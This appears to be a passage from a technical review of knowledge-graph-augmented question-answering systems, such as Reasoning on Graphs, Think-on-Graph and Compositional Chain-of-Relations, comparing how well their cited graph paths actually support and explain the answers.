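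Whether a plan is valid depends only on where it ends. Suppose an invented graph has three paths from Paris:

- the currency path, Paris → capital of → France → currency → euro
- the membership path, Paris → capital of → France → member of → European Union
- the space-agency path, Paris → headquarters of → European Space Agency → budget currency → euro

The currency path and the space-agency path both reach the euro in two hops, so each supplies a training target with a weight of one half. But the space agency's budget is irrelevant to the question. A model that sensibly gave the currency plan a probability of 0.98 and the space-agency plan 0.01 would have a loss of 2.31 (using natural logarithms), while one that gave each plan 0.5 would have a loss of 0.69. On this question, training therefore pushes the model to give the irrelevant plan a probability of one half.

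Accidents like this should partly cancel out over many questions, because few capitals host an agency that budgets in the local currency, whereas *capital of → currency* works for nearly every country. But if the same wrong path leads to the right answer for a whole type of question, the model will learn it.

### Whether the answers depend on the paths

Reasoning on Graphs gave a correct first answer to 85.7% of WebQSP questions and 62.6% of CWQ questions, compared with 64.4% and 34.6% for LLaMA2-Chat-7B without the training or the graph. Luo and colleagues also ran altered versions of the system. The figures are F1 scores:

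| Version | WebQSP | CWQ |
|---|---|---|
| Full system | 70.8 | 56.2 |
| No paths in the prompt | 49.7 | 33.8 |
| Random paths in the prompt | 35.2 | 37.6 |
| Every retrieved endpoint given as an answer | 49.6 | 22.3 |

On WebQSP, random paths lowered the score by 14 points compared with no paths, so the model must have been using the supplied paths at least enough for bad ones to mislead it. Luo and colleagues conclude that random plans are worse than none, but on CWQ random plans did slightly better than none. Other researchers have since tested the model's reliance more directly by giving it misleading triples.

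In the last row, where every endpoint counted as an answer, only 47% of the answers on WebQSP and 19% on CWQ were correct, so the model has to filter out the rest. A reader can see which path the model cites, but not why it chose that one. One question asks for the home stadium of the team that won the 1946 World Series. The program retrieved two paths with identical relations, both through the St. Louis Cardinals. One ended at Busch Stadium and the other at Roger Dean Stadium, the team's spring training ground in Florida. The model correctly chose Busch Stadium and cited the path to it. Nothing in the paths favours either stadium, so the model presumably relied on its memory.

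### Restricting the model to real paths

The model writes its plans without seeing the graph, so it can propose a sequence of relations that cannot be followed there. In *KG-TRACES*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2025) trained a later model that plans the same way and counted these failures. For 11.5% of WebQSP questions and 32.7% of CWQ questions, the program could not follow any of the model's top three plans.

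*Graph-constrained Reasoning* (Luo, Zhao and colleagues, 2024), from much the same group as *Reasoning on Graphs*, removes this problem by using the graph to limit what the model can write. A program first collects every path of up to two hops from the entities in the question and stores them in a prefix tree, a structure that merges paths with the same beginning.

A language model writes one token at a time and gives each possible next token a probability. While the model is writing a path, the program sets that probability to zero for any token that doesn't continue a stored path:

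P(path | q) = Π P(wᵢ | q, earlier tokens) × C(wᵢ | earlier tokens)

Here *wᵢ* is the next token. *C* is 1 if the tokens so far, including *wᵢ*, begin at least one stored path, and 0 otherwise. Once the path is complete, the model writes a proposed answer without the constraint. Beam search produces ten pairs of a path and an answer. A larger general model, such as GPT-4o-mini, reads all ten and gives the final answer, also unconstrained.

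The three invented paths from Paris show how this works. To keep the numbers simple, we assume that each entity or relation is one token and that every step not mentioned below has a probability of 1.

1. After "Paris", the model gives 0.6 to *capital of*, 0.2 to *headquarters of* and 0.2 to *largest city of*. No stored path contains *largest city of*, so the program rules it out.
2. After "France", the model gives 0.7 to *currency* and 0.1 to *member of*. The remaining 0.2 goes to relations that no stored path contains, and the program rules those out too. After "European Space Agency", the model gives 0.9 to *budget currency*.
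3. After "France → currency", the model is torn between "euro" and "French franc", at 0.5 each. The program rules out the franc.

| Path | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Currency | 0.6 × 0.7 × 0.5 | 0.21 |
| Space agency | 0.2 × 0.9 | 0.18 |
| Membership | 0.6 × 0.1 | 0.06 |

If the system keeps two paths, the general model receives the currency path and the space-agency path. Only the currency path is relevant, but both end at the euro, so the general model might treat them as two independent reasons. The constraint also doesn't apply to the proposed answer, so a model that has written a path ending at the euro could still answer "French franc".

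### What the constraint guarantees

Luo and colleagues call reasoning "faithful" when the generated path is in the graph, which this report calls provenance. By that definition, all the paths behind the system's correct answers were faithful on both benchmarks, as the constraint ensures. But they acknowledge that the graph itself may contain errors.

The version without the constraint is more informative. On CWQ, it was right almost as often, but only 48.1% of its correct answers came with a path that was in the graph. One question was where the American football player JaMarcus Russell is from. The model wrote a path from Russell through *place of birth* to Tampa, then answered "Mobile, Alabama", which is correct but clearly did not come from the path. The constraint would have forced the path to end at Mobile and made the evidence look right, but the model might still have been answering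 from memory.

Whether the paths are sufficient to justify the answers also remains open. When asked who the historian Niall Ferguson's wife is, the constrained system gave the path Niall Ferguson → children → Thomas Ferguson → parents → Ayaan Hirsi Ali. Both triples are in the graph and the answer is correct, but two people having a child together doesn't show that they are married. When asked which electorate the Australian politician Anna Bligh represents, the system followed a real path about her government position and answered Queensland, but the correct answer is the district of South Brisbane. Luo and colleagues asked a language model to rate the logical coherence of the generated paths, and the average was 3.9 out of 5.

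Faithfulness, meaning that the answer depends on the cited evidence, is harder to judge here than in Reasoning on Graphs because a second, general model writes the final answer. On WebQSP, the full system found 76.9% of the correct answers, while the smaller model's proposals contained 70.1%. So the general model added some correct answers that the smaller model had not proposed. The experiments don't show whether it took them from the paths or from its training.

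The constraint also does not make a path readable. The path for Anna Bligh passes through a node identified only by the code "m.0cr320w", and the relations have Freebase names such as "government.politician.government_positions_held".

The constraint still has practical advantages. With GPT-4o-mini as the general model, at least one of the system's answers was correct for 92.2% of WebQSP questions and 75.8% of CWQ questions. It needed two model calls per question, whereas Think-on-Graph, which searches the graph step by step, averaged nearly twelve.

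### Labelling each step as retrieved or inferred

KG-TRACES aims to let readers distinguish retrieved facts from remembered ones, which they can't do with MindMap's trees. The model tags each step of its written reasoning as either taken from the graph or inferred from its own knowledge. A second pair of tags marks whether the step helped reach the answer.

Wu and colleagues (a different team from the one that had a model build its own graphs from web searches) trained the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 on the sum of the losses from three tasks. In the first, as in Reasoning on Graphs, the model writes relation paths, such as *teams → mascot* for a question about the mascot of a team in baseball's American League West. In the second, it writes complete paths from memory, such as (American League West, teams, Seattle Mariners) and (Seattle Mariners, mascot, Mariner Moose), so that the system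 can work without a graph. In the third, it writes the tagged reasoning.

The tagged training examples came from a larger model, Qwen-72B-Instruct, which was given the question, the correct answer and a list of candidate paths. The tags therefore record which steps Qwen classified as resting on the graph, not where the smaller model gets its facts. Wu and colleagues used the examples without filtering them, though people who checked 150 afterwards judged 86% of those from WebQSP and 83% of those from CWQ to be sound.

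To test the finished model's tags, Wu and colleagues sampled 150 WebQSP and 150 CWQ questions for which the output contained both kinds of step. They removed the tags and gave an LLM judge, GPT6-Sol, the question, the supplied paths and the reasoning. The judge decided whether the paths supported each claim.

| Tag | Claims | Supported by the paths | Not supported |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the graph | 1,745 | 1,414 (81.0%) | 331 |
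| Inferred | 814 | 212 (26.0%) | 602 |

Wu and colleagues conclude that the tags largely reflect the source of each claim. A claim tagged as coming from the graph was about three times as likely to have support, so the tags do carry information. But readers need them mainly to identify unsupported claims, and they are less reliable for that. Of the 933 unsupported claims, 331 (35%) carried the graph tag. The sample excluded answers in which every step had the same tag, so the error rate across all answers could differ. The figures also depend on the judge, whose decisions Wu and colleagues do not compare with human ones.

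The test also measures only whether claims are supported, and Abbas and colleagues found with cited text that support does not show whether a claim came from the source or from memory. So some of the 212 supported claims tagged "inferred" may be tagged correctly, and some of the 1,414 supported claims with the graph tag may have come from memory.

Without any paths from the graph, KG-TRACES gave a correct first answer to 76.6% of WebQSP questions and 56.5% of CWQ questions. With paths, it reached 87.1% and 65.6%. So it could probably have used memory alone, without the evidence it cited, to answer most of the questions it got right with paths.

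When Wu and colleagues trained the model without the tags, its accuracy with graph paths rose by 1.0 point to 88.1% on WebQSP and by 2.5 points to 68.1% on CWQ. They attribute the system's gains to the training on written reasoning.

Wu and colleagues also tested KG-TRACES on GenMedGPT-5k, one of MindMap's medical datasets, without training the model on medical data. An LLM judge gave KG-TRACES an average score of 0.80 when the model used no graph and 0.75 when it received paths from the medical graph. MindMap scored 0.76. Scores varied widely between answers, but they show no sign that the medical paths helped.

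### When the shortest path is the wrong path

Shortest paths have remained a common training target. *Reliable Reasoning Path* (Xiao, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), for example, adds a second search based on the graph's structure and a step that ranks and prunes the results, but its language model still learns from shortest paths. *Ground-Truth Subgraphs for Better Training and Evaluation of Knowledge Graph Augmented LLMs* (Cattaneo, Luschi and Justus, 2025) introduces GTSQA, a dataset that pairs every question with a reference subgraph, to find out how well shortest paths match the evidence a question needs.

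They built it as follows:

1. A program samples a connected piece of Wikidata, usually of 20 to 100 triples.
2. GPT-4.1 writes a question about it, along with the answer, the entities that the question names, the triples needed to answer it and a SPARQL query.
3. The program runs the query. It discards the question if the results don't include the proposed answer, or if any of the listed triples or entities is missing from the subgraph that the query matches.
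4. Another model rewords the question to sound more natural.
5. The program reruns the query with different subsets of the named entities, to see whether the question can be answered with fewer of them.

The last step identifies questions that can be answered without using all the facts they refer to. One example asks which instrument both Yehonatan Geffen's child and Francis Lickerish play. Wikidata lists only the guitar for Lickerish, so the facts about Geffen's child are unnecessary. The training set includes such questions, but none of the 1,622 test questions are of this kind.

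Cattaneo and colleagues also checked that the reference subgraphs are sufficient. GPT-4o-mini had to answer each test question correctly twice in a row when given the subgraph, and only 8 of 1,630 candidates failed. Without a subgraph, it answered 21% of the test questions, so in most cases it was not relying on memory. Human annotators then reviewed 150 questions, with two people reviewing each. For 92% of the questions, both judged that the query at least mostly matched the question.

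The test questions show how far the shortest paths are from these subgraphs:

| Hops | Average triples in the reference | Average triples on shortest paths | Reference triples that lie on shortest paths | Shortest-path triples that are in the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.4 | 2.7 | 100% | 91.0% |
| 2 | 3.1 | 19.6 | 89.8% | 52.7% |
| 3 | 3.6 | 46.3 | 54.7% | 29.6% |
| 4 | 4.0 | 100.4 | 27.5% | 13.3% |

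For four-hop questions, only 13% of the triples on shortest paths belong to the reference subgraph, and more than 72% of the reference triples are not on those paths.

There are two reasons for this. First, a shortcut may bypass the reasoning. A question in the dataset asks for the canonization status of the grandchild of Gregory the Illuminator, the saint credited with converting Armenia to Christianity. The reference path goes from Gregory to his child, to his grandchild, and then to "saint". But Gregory is a saint himself, so the shortest path is the single triple (Gregory the Illuminator, canonization status, saint), which ends at the right answer but is about the wrong person. Second, the number of equally short paths between two entities grows rapidly with distance, and at most a few of them are relevant. The space-agency path in the invented graph is one of these equally short paths.

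Cattaneo and colleagues concede that a path outside the reference can still be valid reasoning. One question asks which country contains the administrative region that includes Nieuw-Weerdinge, a Dutch village. The reference path goes through the municipality of Emmen to the Netherlands, but the direct triple (Nieuw-Weerdinge, country, Netherlands) answers the question just as well. Wikidata also contains inverse relations, such as *child* and *father*, so two different paths can have the same meaning. The percentages in the table therefore overstate how much of the shortest-path evidence is bad.

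To see how much this matters, they gave GPT-4o-mini all the triples on the shortest paths instead of the reference subgraph. It did worse on question types whose shortest paths contained fewer of the reference triples, and its accuracy fell sharply as the number of hops increased. So valid alternatives cannot account for most of the mismatch on questions with many hops. But some of the decline may be due to the number of triples the model had to search, which was about 100 on four-hop questions, compared with four in the reference.

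The problem is milder on the benchmarks that Reasoning on Graphs used. No WebQSP question needs more than two hops, and only about a fifth of CWQ questions need three or more. If Freebase resembles Wikidata in this respect, most of the true evidence was on the shortest paths, along with much that was irrelevant. The table also counts triples, while Reasoning on Graphs learns sequences of relations, so its plans could contain a different amount of noise.

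Cattaneo and colleagues measured the effect on Reasoning on Graphs directly by training it on GTSQA with each kind of target. GPT-5-mini wrote the final answers, and the figures are averages over three training runs:

| Measure | Trained on shortest paths | Trained on reference subgraphs |
|---|---|---|
| Questions with a correct answer | 64.2% | 67.5% |
| Correct answer entities retrieved | 70.7% | 71.8% |
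| Reference triples retrieved | 46.4% | 54.7% |
| Retrieved triples that are in the reference | 10.0% | 24.0% |

Replacing shortest paths with better training targets more than doubled the share of retrieved triples that were relevant, but raised answer accuracy by only about three points. A benchmark that scores only answers would therefore show little of the improvement in evidence retrieval.

Even with better training targets, models that answer from paths can still have trouble with questions that name several entities. About 70% of the GTSQA test questions name two or more entities, and the evidence has to connect them. One training question asks who directed the Italian film, originally in French, that is based on a particular novel by Alexandre Dumas. A path from Italy through some other Italian film to its director exists in the graph but doesn't answer the question, because the same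 film must meet all the conditions. Cattaneo and colleagues found that systems of this kind choose paths from each entity more or less independently, which makes it hard for them to find the entity where the paths should meet.

Graph-constrained reasoning has the same difficulty, even though every path it generates exists in the graph. On GTSQA, only 27% of the triples it retrieved were in the reference subgraph, and it retrieved 41% of the reference triples. Part of the shortfall comes from its two-hop limit, which Cattaneo and colleagues kept because longer paths took too much computation. But it did worse than Reasoning on Graphs even on some questions that need only two hops. It held up better on questions whose relations had not appeared in training, because the prefix tree supplied the relation names, which Reasoning on Graphs has to generate from what it learned in training.

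## Think-on-Graph and Chain-of-Relations: finding the answer by searching the graph

Reasoning on Graphs plans a route before consulting the graph, so the route may not exist there. A model can instead search the graph step by step, choosing at each entity where to go next. *Think-on-Graph* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind that needs no training. Its evidence is the set of paths remaining when the search stops.

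### Choosing a way through the graph

Think-on-Graph applies beam search to the graph, keeping only the paths that a language model ranks as most promising after each hop. Sun and colleagues kept three paths (the width, *N*) and searched at most three hops (the depth, *D*). One of their examples asks about the majority party in the country where Canberra is.

1. The model picks out the entities in the question, here only Canberra.
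2. A program lists every relation that Canberra has in the graph, and the model keeps three: *capital of*, *country* and *territory*.
3. The program follows these relations, and the model scores the entities at the other end. Two of the paths lead to Australia and one to the Australian Capital Territory.
4. The model reads the paths and judges whether they are enough to answer the question. If they aren't, the search continues from the new entities.
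5. Once the paths seem sufficient, the model writes an answer from them. If they still seem insufficient at the maximum depth, it answers from memory alone.

The graph in this example has no *majority party* relation. The search finds (Australia, prime minister, Anthony Albanese), and the model adds from memory which party Albanese belongs to. Sun and colleagues present this as a strength, because the system can answer despite a gap in the graph. But the path the reader sees ends at Albanese and doesn't include his party.

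Each round takes up to *N* model calls to choose relations, *N* to choose entities and one to judge sufficiency. One more call writes the answer:

maximum calls = 2ND + D + 1

With a width and depth of three, the maximum is 22, but many searches stop early, and Sun and colleagues report an average of 14.3 on CWQ. They also tried a variant that takes less computation, in which the model chooses only relations and the search continues from randomly chosen entities. Using ChatGPT, it answered 58.9% of CWQ questions correctly, compared with 57.1% for the full method. The model's choice of entities seems to have added little on that benchmark.

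The width matters more. When the search kept only the single best path, it could not recover from a wrong step, and its accuracy on a sample of CWQ questions was 30.1%, below the 37.6% that ChatGPT achieved with a chain of thought and no graph. With three paths, accuracy was 58.8%.

### What the paths leave to memory

Sun and colleagues also traced where the correct answers came from. Roughly 20% came from the model's memory alone, and another 7% combined memory with the paths. One question in the second group was which state the team with the fight song "Renegade" is from. The search found that the song belongs to the Pittsburgh Steelers, and the model supplied Pennsylvania. Without the graph, the model had answered Florida, apparently because Renegade is also a mascot of Florida State's team. So the path probably changed the answer, but it isn't enough to establish that answer, because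 it doesn't include where the Steelers are.

Sun and colleagues compared the relations on the paths for correct answers with those in the benchmark's reference query. On average, the relations were identical in 30% of cases and had nothing in common in 21%. Sun and colleagues treat the paths with no relations in common as newly discovered routes to the answer. Some may be, but Cattaneo and colleagues later showed how often a path can reach the right answer for the wrong reason.

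One of the paper's examples looks like such a case. The question is which stadium the baseball team with the Phillie Phanatic mascot uses for spring training. Think-on-Graph went from the mascot to the Philadelphia Phillies, then followed a relation called *arena stadium* to Bright House Field. That answer is correct according to the benchmark, but the relation doesn't mention spring training, so a reader could easily mistake the stadium for the team's home ground in Philadelphia.

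The name was also out of date. Without the graph, ChatGPT answered "Spectrum Field", a later name for the same stadium. That name was also out of date by 2023, since the stadium became BayCare Ballpark in 2021. The graph replaced one old name with an older one, and the benchmark counted the older one as correct. Sun and colleagues point out that a person who sees the path can find the outdated triple and correct it. This is an advantage over an answer with no evidence, but it depends on someone noticing the error.

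### When three paths are too few

A narrow beam is risky when one relation leads to many entities. *Plan-on-Graph* (Chen, Tong and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with the question of which Taylor Swift song has won an American Music Award. The first hop leads to a long list of songs, and the search must choose among them before it has retrieved any awards. It keeps three and drops "Blank Space", the correct answer. None of the three leads to the award, so the model answers "Love Story" from memory. *Plan-Answer-Refine-on-Graph* (2026) also states that searches of this kind can discard correct candidates too early.

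In Plan-on-Graph, the model first splits the question into sub-objectives, such as finding the songs and then finding their awards. It can select any number of relations and entities as relevant. After each round, it records the information it has on each sub-objective. If that isn't enough to answer the question, it decides whether to continue or return to an entity it passed over earlier.

Going back helped on a CWQ question about who controls the place where the film *The Naked and the Dead* is set. The graph gives the location as Panama. The search first followed a relation from "President of Panama" to the office's jurisdiction, which didn't lead to a person. It then returned to the office, followed *office holders* and found Juan Carlos Varela. Think-on-Graph continued along the wrong path and answered from memory that the United States Army was in control.

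With GPT-3.5, Plan-on-Graph answered 63.2% of CWQ questions correctly, six points more than Think-on-Graph. Its accuracy fell to 61.3% with a fixed search width and to 59.4% when it could not backtrack. Plan-on-Graph averaged 13.3 model calls per question. Chen and colleagues give 22.6 for Think-on-Graph, but Sun and colleagues reported 14.3, so the actual reduction in calls may be smaller.

Plan-on-Graph doesn't separate retrieved facts from the model's own knowledge any better than Think-on-Graph does. The model may use its own knowledge both in the final answer and in its notes on the sub-objectives, so a claim it recalls in the first round can later be mistaken for a retrieved fact.

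### Searching with relations only

In *Compositional Chain-of-Relations for Faithful Knowledge Graph Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Liu, Zhou and Wang (August 2026) proposed a method in which the model never chooses between entities on the way to the answer. Their example question is which American directors have worked with a winner of the Best Actor Oscar.

The first hop from the award leads to 97 actors. With a beam of three, the search discards 94 of them and cannot reach any director who worked only with those 94. Some actors appear in the graph only as codes, such as "m.0f4vbz" for Adrien Brody, which give the model no basis for keeping or dropping them. The question also requires the directors to be American. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph rely largely on the model's memory to check such conditions. In the paper's illustration, the model wrongly keeps Tom Hooper,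 who is British.

Compositional Chain-of-Relations builds two chains. The main chain leads from the award to the directors:

award → *winner* → actors → *worked with* → directors

The system builds this chain one relation at a time. A program lists the relations that could come next, and the model keeps the best three. The model then judges whether the chain makes sense so far and whether it has reached the kind of thing the question asks for. After *winner*, the chain has reached actors, so the model extends it. After *worked with*, it has reached directors, but the word "American" is still unused. If the chain had gone wrong, the system would have returned to one of the other relations it had kept.

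The model next restates the unused condition as a separate question, "Among all directors, who is from America?", and decides which entities the condition applies to. It correctly chooses the directors and builds a constraint chain from them through *nationality* to America. If it had applied the condition to the actors instead, the result would have been directors of any nationality who had worked with American winners.

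A program then joins the two chains into one database query. In simplified form:

```
SELECT ?director WHERE {
  BestActorOscar  winner       ?actor .
  ?actor          workedWith   ?director .
  ?director       nationality  America .
}
```

The variable `?actor` stands for all 97 winners at once, whether or not they have readable names. If *C* is the set of directors that the main chain returns and *S* is the set that the combined query returns, the final answer is their intersection:

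answer = C ∩ S

Suppose *C* contains Steven Spielberg and Tom Hooper. The nationality condition removes Hooper, so *S* and the answer contain only Spielberg. The combined query repeats the main chain, so everything in *S* is already in *C*, and intersecting the two sets gives *S*.

The method still has a beam of three, but now for relations. If the correct relation isn't among the three the model keeps, the system cannot return to it later. This should happen less often than losing a correct entity, since an award has far fewer kinds of relation than winners.

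When the search fails, the system relies on the model's own knowledge. If it has a main chain but can't build a constraint chain, the model uses that knowledge to filter the candidates. If it can't build a main chain, the model answers by chain of thought, without the graph.

Liu and colleagues illustrate the method with a question about which team with the fight song "Bow Down to Washington" the basketball player Nate Robinson played for. The main chain found eight teams, and the constraint chain reduced them to the expected answer, Washington Huskies football. This took six model calls. Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph each used 30 or more and answered "University of Washington", which counts as wrong. Many readers would accept that answer, since the song belongs to the university as a whole, so the example shows greater precision more than better knowledge.

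### The knowledge-grounded rate

An F1 score doesn't show whether an answer came from the graph. Liu and colleagues therefore introduced a second measure, the knowledge-grounded rate, which gives each question a weight according to the source of its final answer:

- 1 if the answer came entirely from the graph
- 0.5 if the graph supplied partial results, such as a list of candidates, and the model settled the answer using its own knowledge
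- 0 if the answer came from the model's memory alone

For Compositional Chain-of-Relations, these weights correspond to no fallback, the first fallback and the second. The rate is the average weight over *n* questions, and Faithful-F1 is the rate multiplied by the ordinary F1 score:

knowledge-grounded rate = (1/n) × Σ wᵢ

Faithful-F1 = knowledge-grounded rate × F1

On CWQ with GPT-4.1-mini, the results were as follows, with all figures in percent:

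| System | F1 | Knowledge-grounded rate | Faithful-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought | 35.2 | 0 | 0 |
| Think-on-Graph | 41.2 | 30.3 | 12.5 |
| Plan-on-Graph | 42.2 | 37.1 | 15.7 |
| Compositional Chain-of-Relations | 57.8 | 69.1 | 39.9 |

The two older systems search the graph at length, but their F1 scores are only six or seven points higher than that of a model with no graph. Their low rates suggest that this is because many of their searches end in an answer from memory. The new method's F1 is 15.6 points higher than Plan-on-Graph's. Without the constraint chain, which lets the system check conditions against the graph, its F1 was 52.0, so it kept nearly two-thirds of that lead.

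The constraint chain had a larger effect on the knowledge-grounded rate, which was 49.8 without it. Part of that gain follows from the definition, because a condition counts fully when a query applies it but only half when the model applies it from memory. Because of the half weight, even a filter that doesn't use the graph can raise the rate. Removing the model's memory-based filter lowered it from 42.6 to 29.8 in a version that already lacked the constraint chain and the ability to go back.

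Very different mixtures can produce the same average of these weights. A rate of 69.1 could mean that 69% of the answers came entirely from the graph and the rest from memory, or that 38% came entirely from the graph and the rest were mixed. The labels are probably also less certain for Think-on-Graph and Plan-on-Graph, because a model writes their final answers and someone has to decide whether it added anything of its own.

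Another weakness of Faithful-F1 is that it multiplies two averages instead of scoring each question. Suppose two systems each answer ten questions, five from the graph and five from memory, and each gets five right. All of the first system's correct answers come from the graph, and all of the second's come from memory. Both systems still have an F1 of 0.5, a rate of 0.5 and a Faithful-F1 of 0.25.

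Even so, a full weight of 1 is stronger evidence here than a real path is in the earlier systems. When a query produces the answer, no model rewrites the result, so the answer depends on the triples. Deleting the triple that gives Spielberg's nationality would remove him from the answer. Decoding limited to real paths doesn't guarantee this dependence, since a model still writes the answer after the path. The query therefore guarantees provenance and, for the final step, faithfulness in this report's sense. It doesn't guarantee sufficiency, because the model still decides what to ask the database. If the model overlooked the word "American" and stopped after the main chain, the query would run without error and return Hooper along with Spielberg, and the question would still get a weight of 1.

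A comparison of two models suggests that a system can complete many more of its searches in the graph with little gain in accuracy. On 500 CWQ questions with explicit conditions, replacing GPT-4.1-mini with the newer GPT-5.4-mini raised the knowledge-grounded rate from 61.9 to 77.3, but raised F1 only from 62.3 to 65.1.

### Queries that run but misread the question

*Less but Sufficient* (Jwa, Oh and colleagues, 2026) measured in November 2026 how often a query succeeds but gives a wrong answer. Its derivability check tests, without a language model, whether an answer follows from a set of facts.

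On WebQSP, the check first uses training questions to predict a chain of relations. To answer "who did vladimir lenin marry?", it finds the ten training questions with the most similar wording. Each counts as a vote for the chain in its own reference query, with more weight for closer wording. One chain must receive at least 60% of the vote. Here, the chain from a person to a marriage record to the spouse receives 89%. A program follows that chain from Lenin to Nadezhda Krupskaya. The check passes if the chain, along with any conditions that the similar questions share, leads to at least one answer.

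It passed for 743 of the 1,628 WebQSP test questions. In 158 of those cases, or 21%, the answer was wrong:

| Problem | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| The chain matched no reference query for the question | 55 |
| The chain was right, but the result included extra answers | 69 |
| The chain was right, but some correct answers were missing | 21 |
| The chain was right, but the answers only partly overlapped the correct ones or were entirely different | 13 |

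The extra answers mostly came from missed conditions. In 63 of the 69 cases, the predicted query lacked a condition that the reference query had. In 38 of those 63, the condition concerned a date, an order or the word "now", and the version of the graph used in this experiment has no dates. A chain for a question about a country's current president would therefore return every president the graph lists for that country.

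All 743 answers came from executed queries, so each would get full weight under Liu and colleagues' definition, and the knowledge-grounded rate on these questions would be 100% even though one answer in five was wrong. The error rate for Compositional Chain-of-Relations may be quite different, because a language model builds its queries. Some of the 158 answers counted as wrong may be right, because Zhang and colleagues found many errors in WebQSP's labels. On the harder CWQ, the check passed for only 417 of 3,531 questions, and only 52% of those answers were correct.

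Jwa and colleagues found that the system is right much more often if it answers only when the check passes and the query returns exactly one answer. This stricter rule avoids many of the cases in which a missed condition lets extra answers through. On questions set aside in advance, 79 of 88 such answers were right on WebQSP and 70 of 73 on CWQ. However, the rule answered only 18% of the WebQSP questions and 5% of the CWQ questions.

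Think-on-Graph relies on the model itself to judge whether the evidence is enough, and models often answer when it isn't, so an outside check is still useful. Jwa and colleagues deleted facts from the evidence for WebQSP questions and looked at the cases where the remaining facts no longer supported an answer. Seven open models still answered 25 to 43% of those questions, although they could decline.

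The predicted chains also produce shorter evidence than a search does. On average, the seven models gave the complete set of correct answers for 54.1% of WebQSP questions when they read the facts that the chains selected, compared with 29.0% when they read the facts that Think-on-Graph collected.

### Checking the facts against each other

The derivability check assumes the facts are true. Jwa and colleagues added a contradiction to family stories, and the check still passed 99.9% of them because an answer could still be derived. The researchers built a separate consistency check to find false facts. For each fact, it looks for another path between the same two entities and flags the fact if that path implies a conflicting relation.

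Suppose the evidence states that Mary is Sam's sister and also, falsely, that Sam is Mary's parent. The second statement contradicts the first, which implies that they are siblings. The check for such contradictions can use written rules for family relations, but for other graphs it learns from random walks which relations tend to hold between the ends of a given path. The learned version detected 83 to 100% of the contradictions that Jwa and colleagues inserted.

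Most of those insertions created the second path that the check needs, but ordinary evidence rarely has one. In the short sets of facts that the system selected for WebQSP and CWQ, only 451 of 17,881 facts between named entities (2.5%) had a second path. In a simple reasoning path, each triple is the only link between its two entities. If the second of the two triples about Paris and the euro said that France uses the rupee, the check would have nothing to compare it with, because nothing else in the evidence would connect France to a currency. Evidence short enough to read easily therefore tends to offer few chances for cross-checking.

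Adding more facts did not solve the problem. SubgraphRAG, which supplies up to 100 facts per question, gave at least one fact a second path in 92.7% of WebQSP cases. But when Jwa and colleagues added a reversed fact to these larger sets, the check flagged only 1.2% of the sets, no more than it had flagged without the false fact. Large graphs contain many combinations of relations that are rare but true, so a false one is harder to pick out.

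The check also raises false alarms even when it has evidence. In the short sets, it flagged 27.6% of the facts that had a second path and were not confirmed errors. Jwa and colleagues also used language models to compare facts with Wikidata and find errors already in the graph. These errors appeared 32 times in the short sets, only two of them with a second path. The check flagged both, along with true facts that looked equally suspicious.

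False facts are hardest to catch when they enter the graph before the system selects its evidence. Jwa and colleagues tested this by replacing the object of a needed triple, as if changing "euro" to "rupee". On WebQSP, 43.1% of the questions with such a replacement got a wrong answer that neither check caught. The consistency check detected the false fact in only 2 of 1,132 cases.

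## The corrupted ConceptNet experiment: can a model do well on false evidence?

A false triple that escapes every check does harm only if the model uses it. In *Learning to Deceive Knowledge Graph Augmented Models via Targeted Perturbation*, Raman, Chan and colleagues (2021) falsified a whole knowledge graph to see how much the answers depended on it. On one benchmark, a model kept nearly all of the accuracy it had gained from the graph. This casts doubt on explanations that cite a path in the graph as the reason for an answer.

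### Corrupting the graph after training

The models in this experiment are older and smaller than chatbots, and they choose among answer options instead of writing text. A text encoder turns the question and one answer option into a vector, and a graph encoder turns a subgraph connecting the two into another vector. The model combines these vectors into a score for each option and picks the highest-scoring one. The best-performing model, MHGRN, also gives each path in the subgraph an attention weight, and researchers can present the path with the highest weight as an explanation.

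The facts came from ConceptNet, a graph of everyday knowledge. One question asks where a child is likely to sit at a desk, and the options are a schoolroom, a furniture store, a patio, an office building and a library. The subgraph links "child", "sit" and "desk" to "schoolroom" through relations such as *capable of* and *at location*.

Raman and colleagues trained each model on the real graph and then froze its weights. They altered the graph and compared the model's accuracy on the original and altered graphs. Freezing matters because a model trained on the altered graph could learn what the wrong labels stood for.

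They used four simple alterations and a learned one. These invented triples show how each works:

| Alteration | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Relation swapping: two triples exchange relations | (desk, at location, schoolroom), (child, capable of, sit) | (desk, capable of, schoolroom), (child, at location, sit) |
| Relation replacement: a triple gets the relation that fits it worst | (desk, at location, schoolroom) | (desk, desires, schoolroom) |
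| Edge rewiring: a triple gets an object that had no link to its subject | (desk, at location, schoolroom) | (desk, at location, volcano) |
| Edge deletion | (desk, at location, schoolroom) | no triple |
| Learned relation replacement: a trained program chooses the new relation | (desk, at location, schoolroom) | (desk, antonym, schoolroom) |

The program in the last row was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for keeping the model accurate and for moving the graph's meaning far from the original. In effect, it searched for false facts that didn't make the model much less accurate.

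To measure how far the meaning had moved, Raman and colleagues used a separate model that estimates how likely a triple is to belong in the original graph. If *s* is that estimate, between 0 and 1, the semantic similarity of an altered graph with *n* triples is the average:

similarity = (1/n) × Σ s(triple)

Two more scores compare the graphs' structure. The first compares how densely each entity's neighbours connect to one another, and the second compares how many edges the entities have. On both question sets, every alteration lowered the first score from 1 to about 0.16 or less. Changing a relation leaves the link in place, so these scores must also depend on relation labels, and a low score doesn't mean that the entities are no longer connected.

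### Two benchmarks, two different results

The main results are for graphs altered throughout. For MHGRN, accuracy (in percent) and semantic similarity were as follows on CommonsenseQA, whose questions come from ConceptNet itself, and OpenBookQA, a set of elementary science questions:

| Graph | CommonsenseQA accuracy | Similarity | OpenBookQA accuracy | Similarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.41 | – | 62.00 | – |
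| Original | 57.21 | 0.940 | 68.00 | 0.934 |
| Relations swapped | 53.42 | 0.831 | 67.30 | 0.857 |
| Relations replaced | 52.22 | 0.329 | 67.60 | 0.269 |
| Edges rewired | 52.22 | 0.505 | 67.00 | 0.620 |
| Edges deleted | 51.00 | 0.933 | 67.60 | 0.923 |
| Learned replacement | 55.52 | 0.314 | 67.70 | 0.248 |

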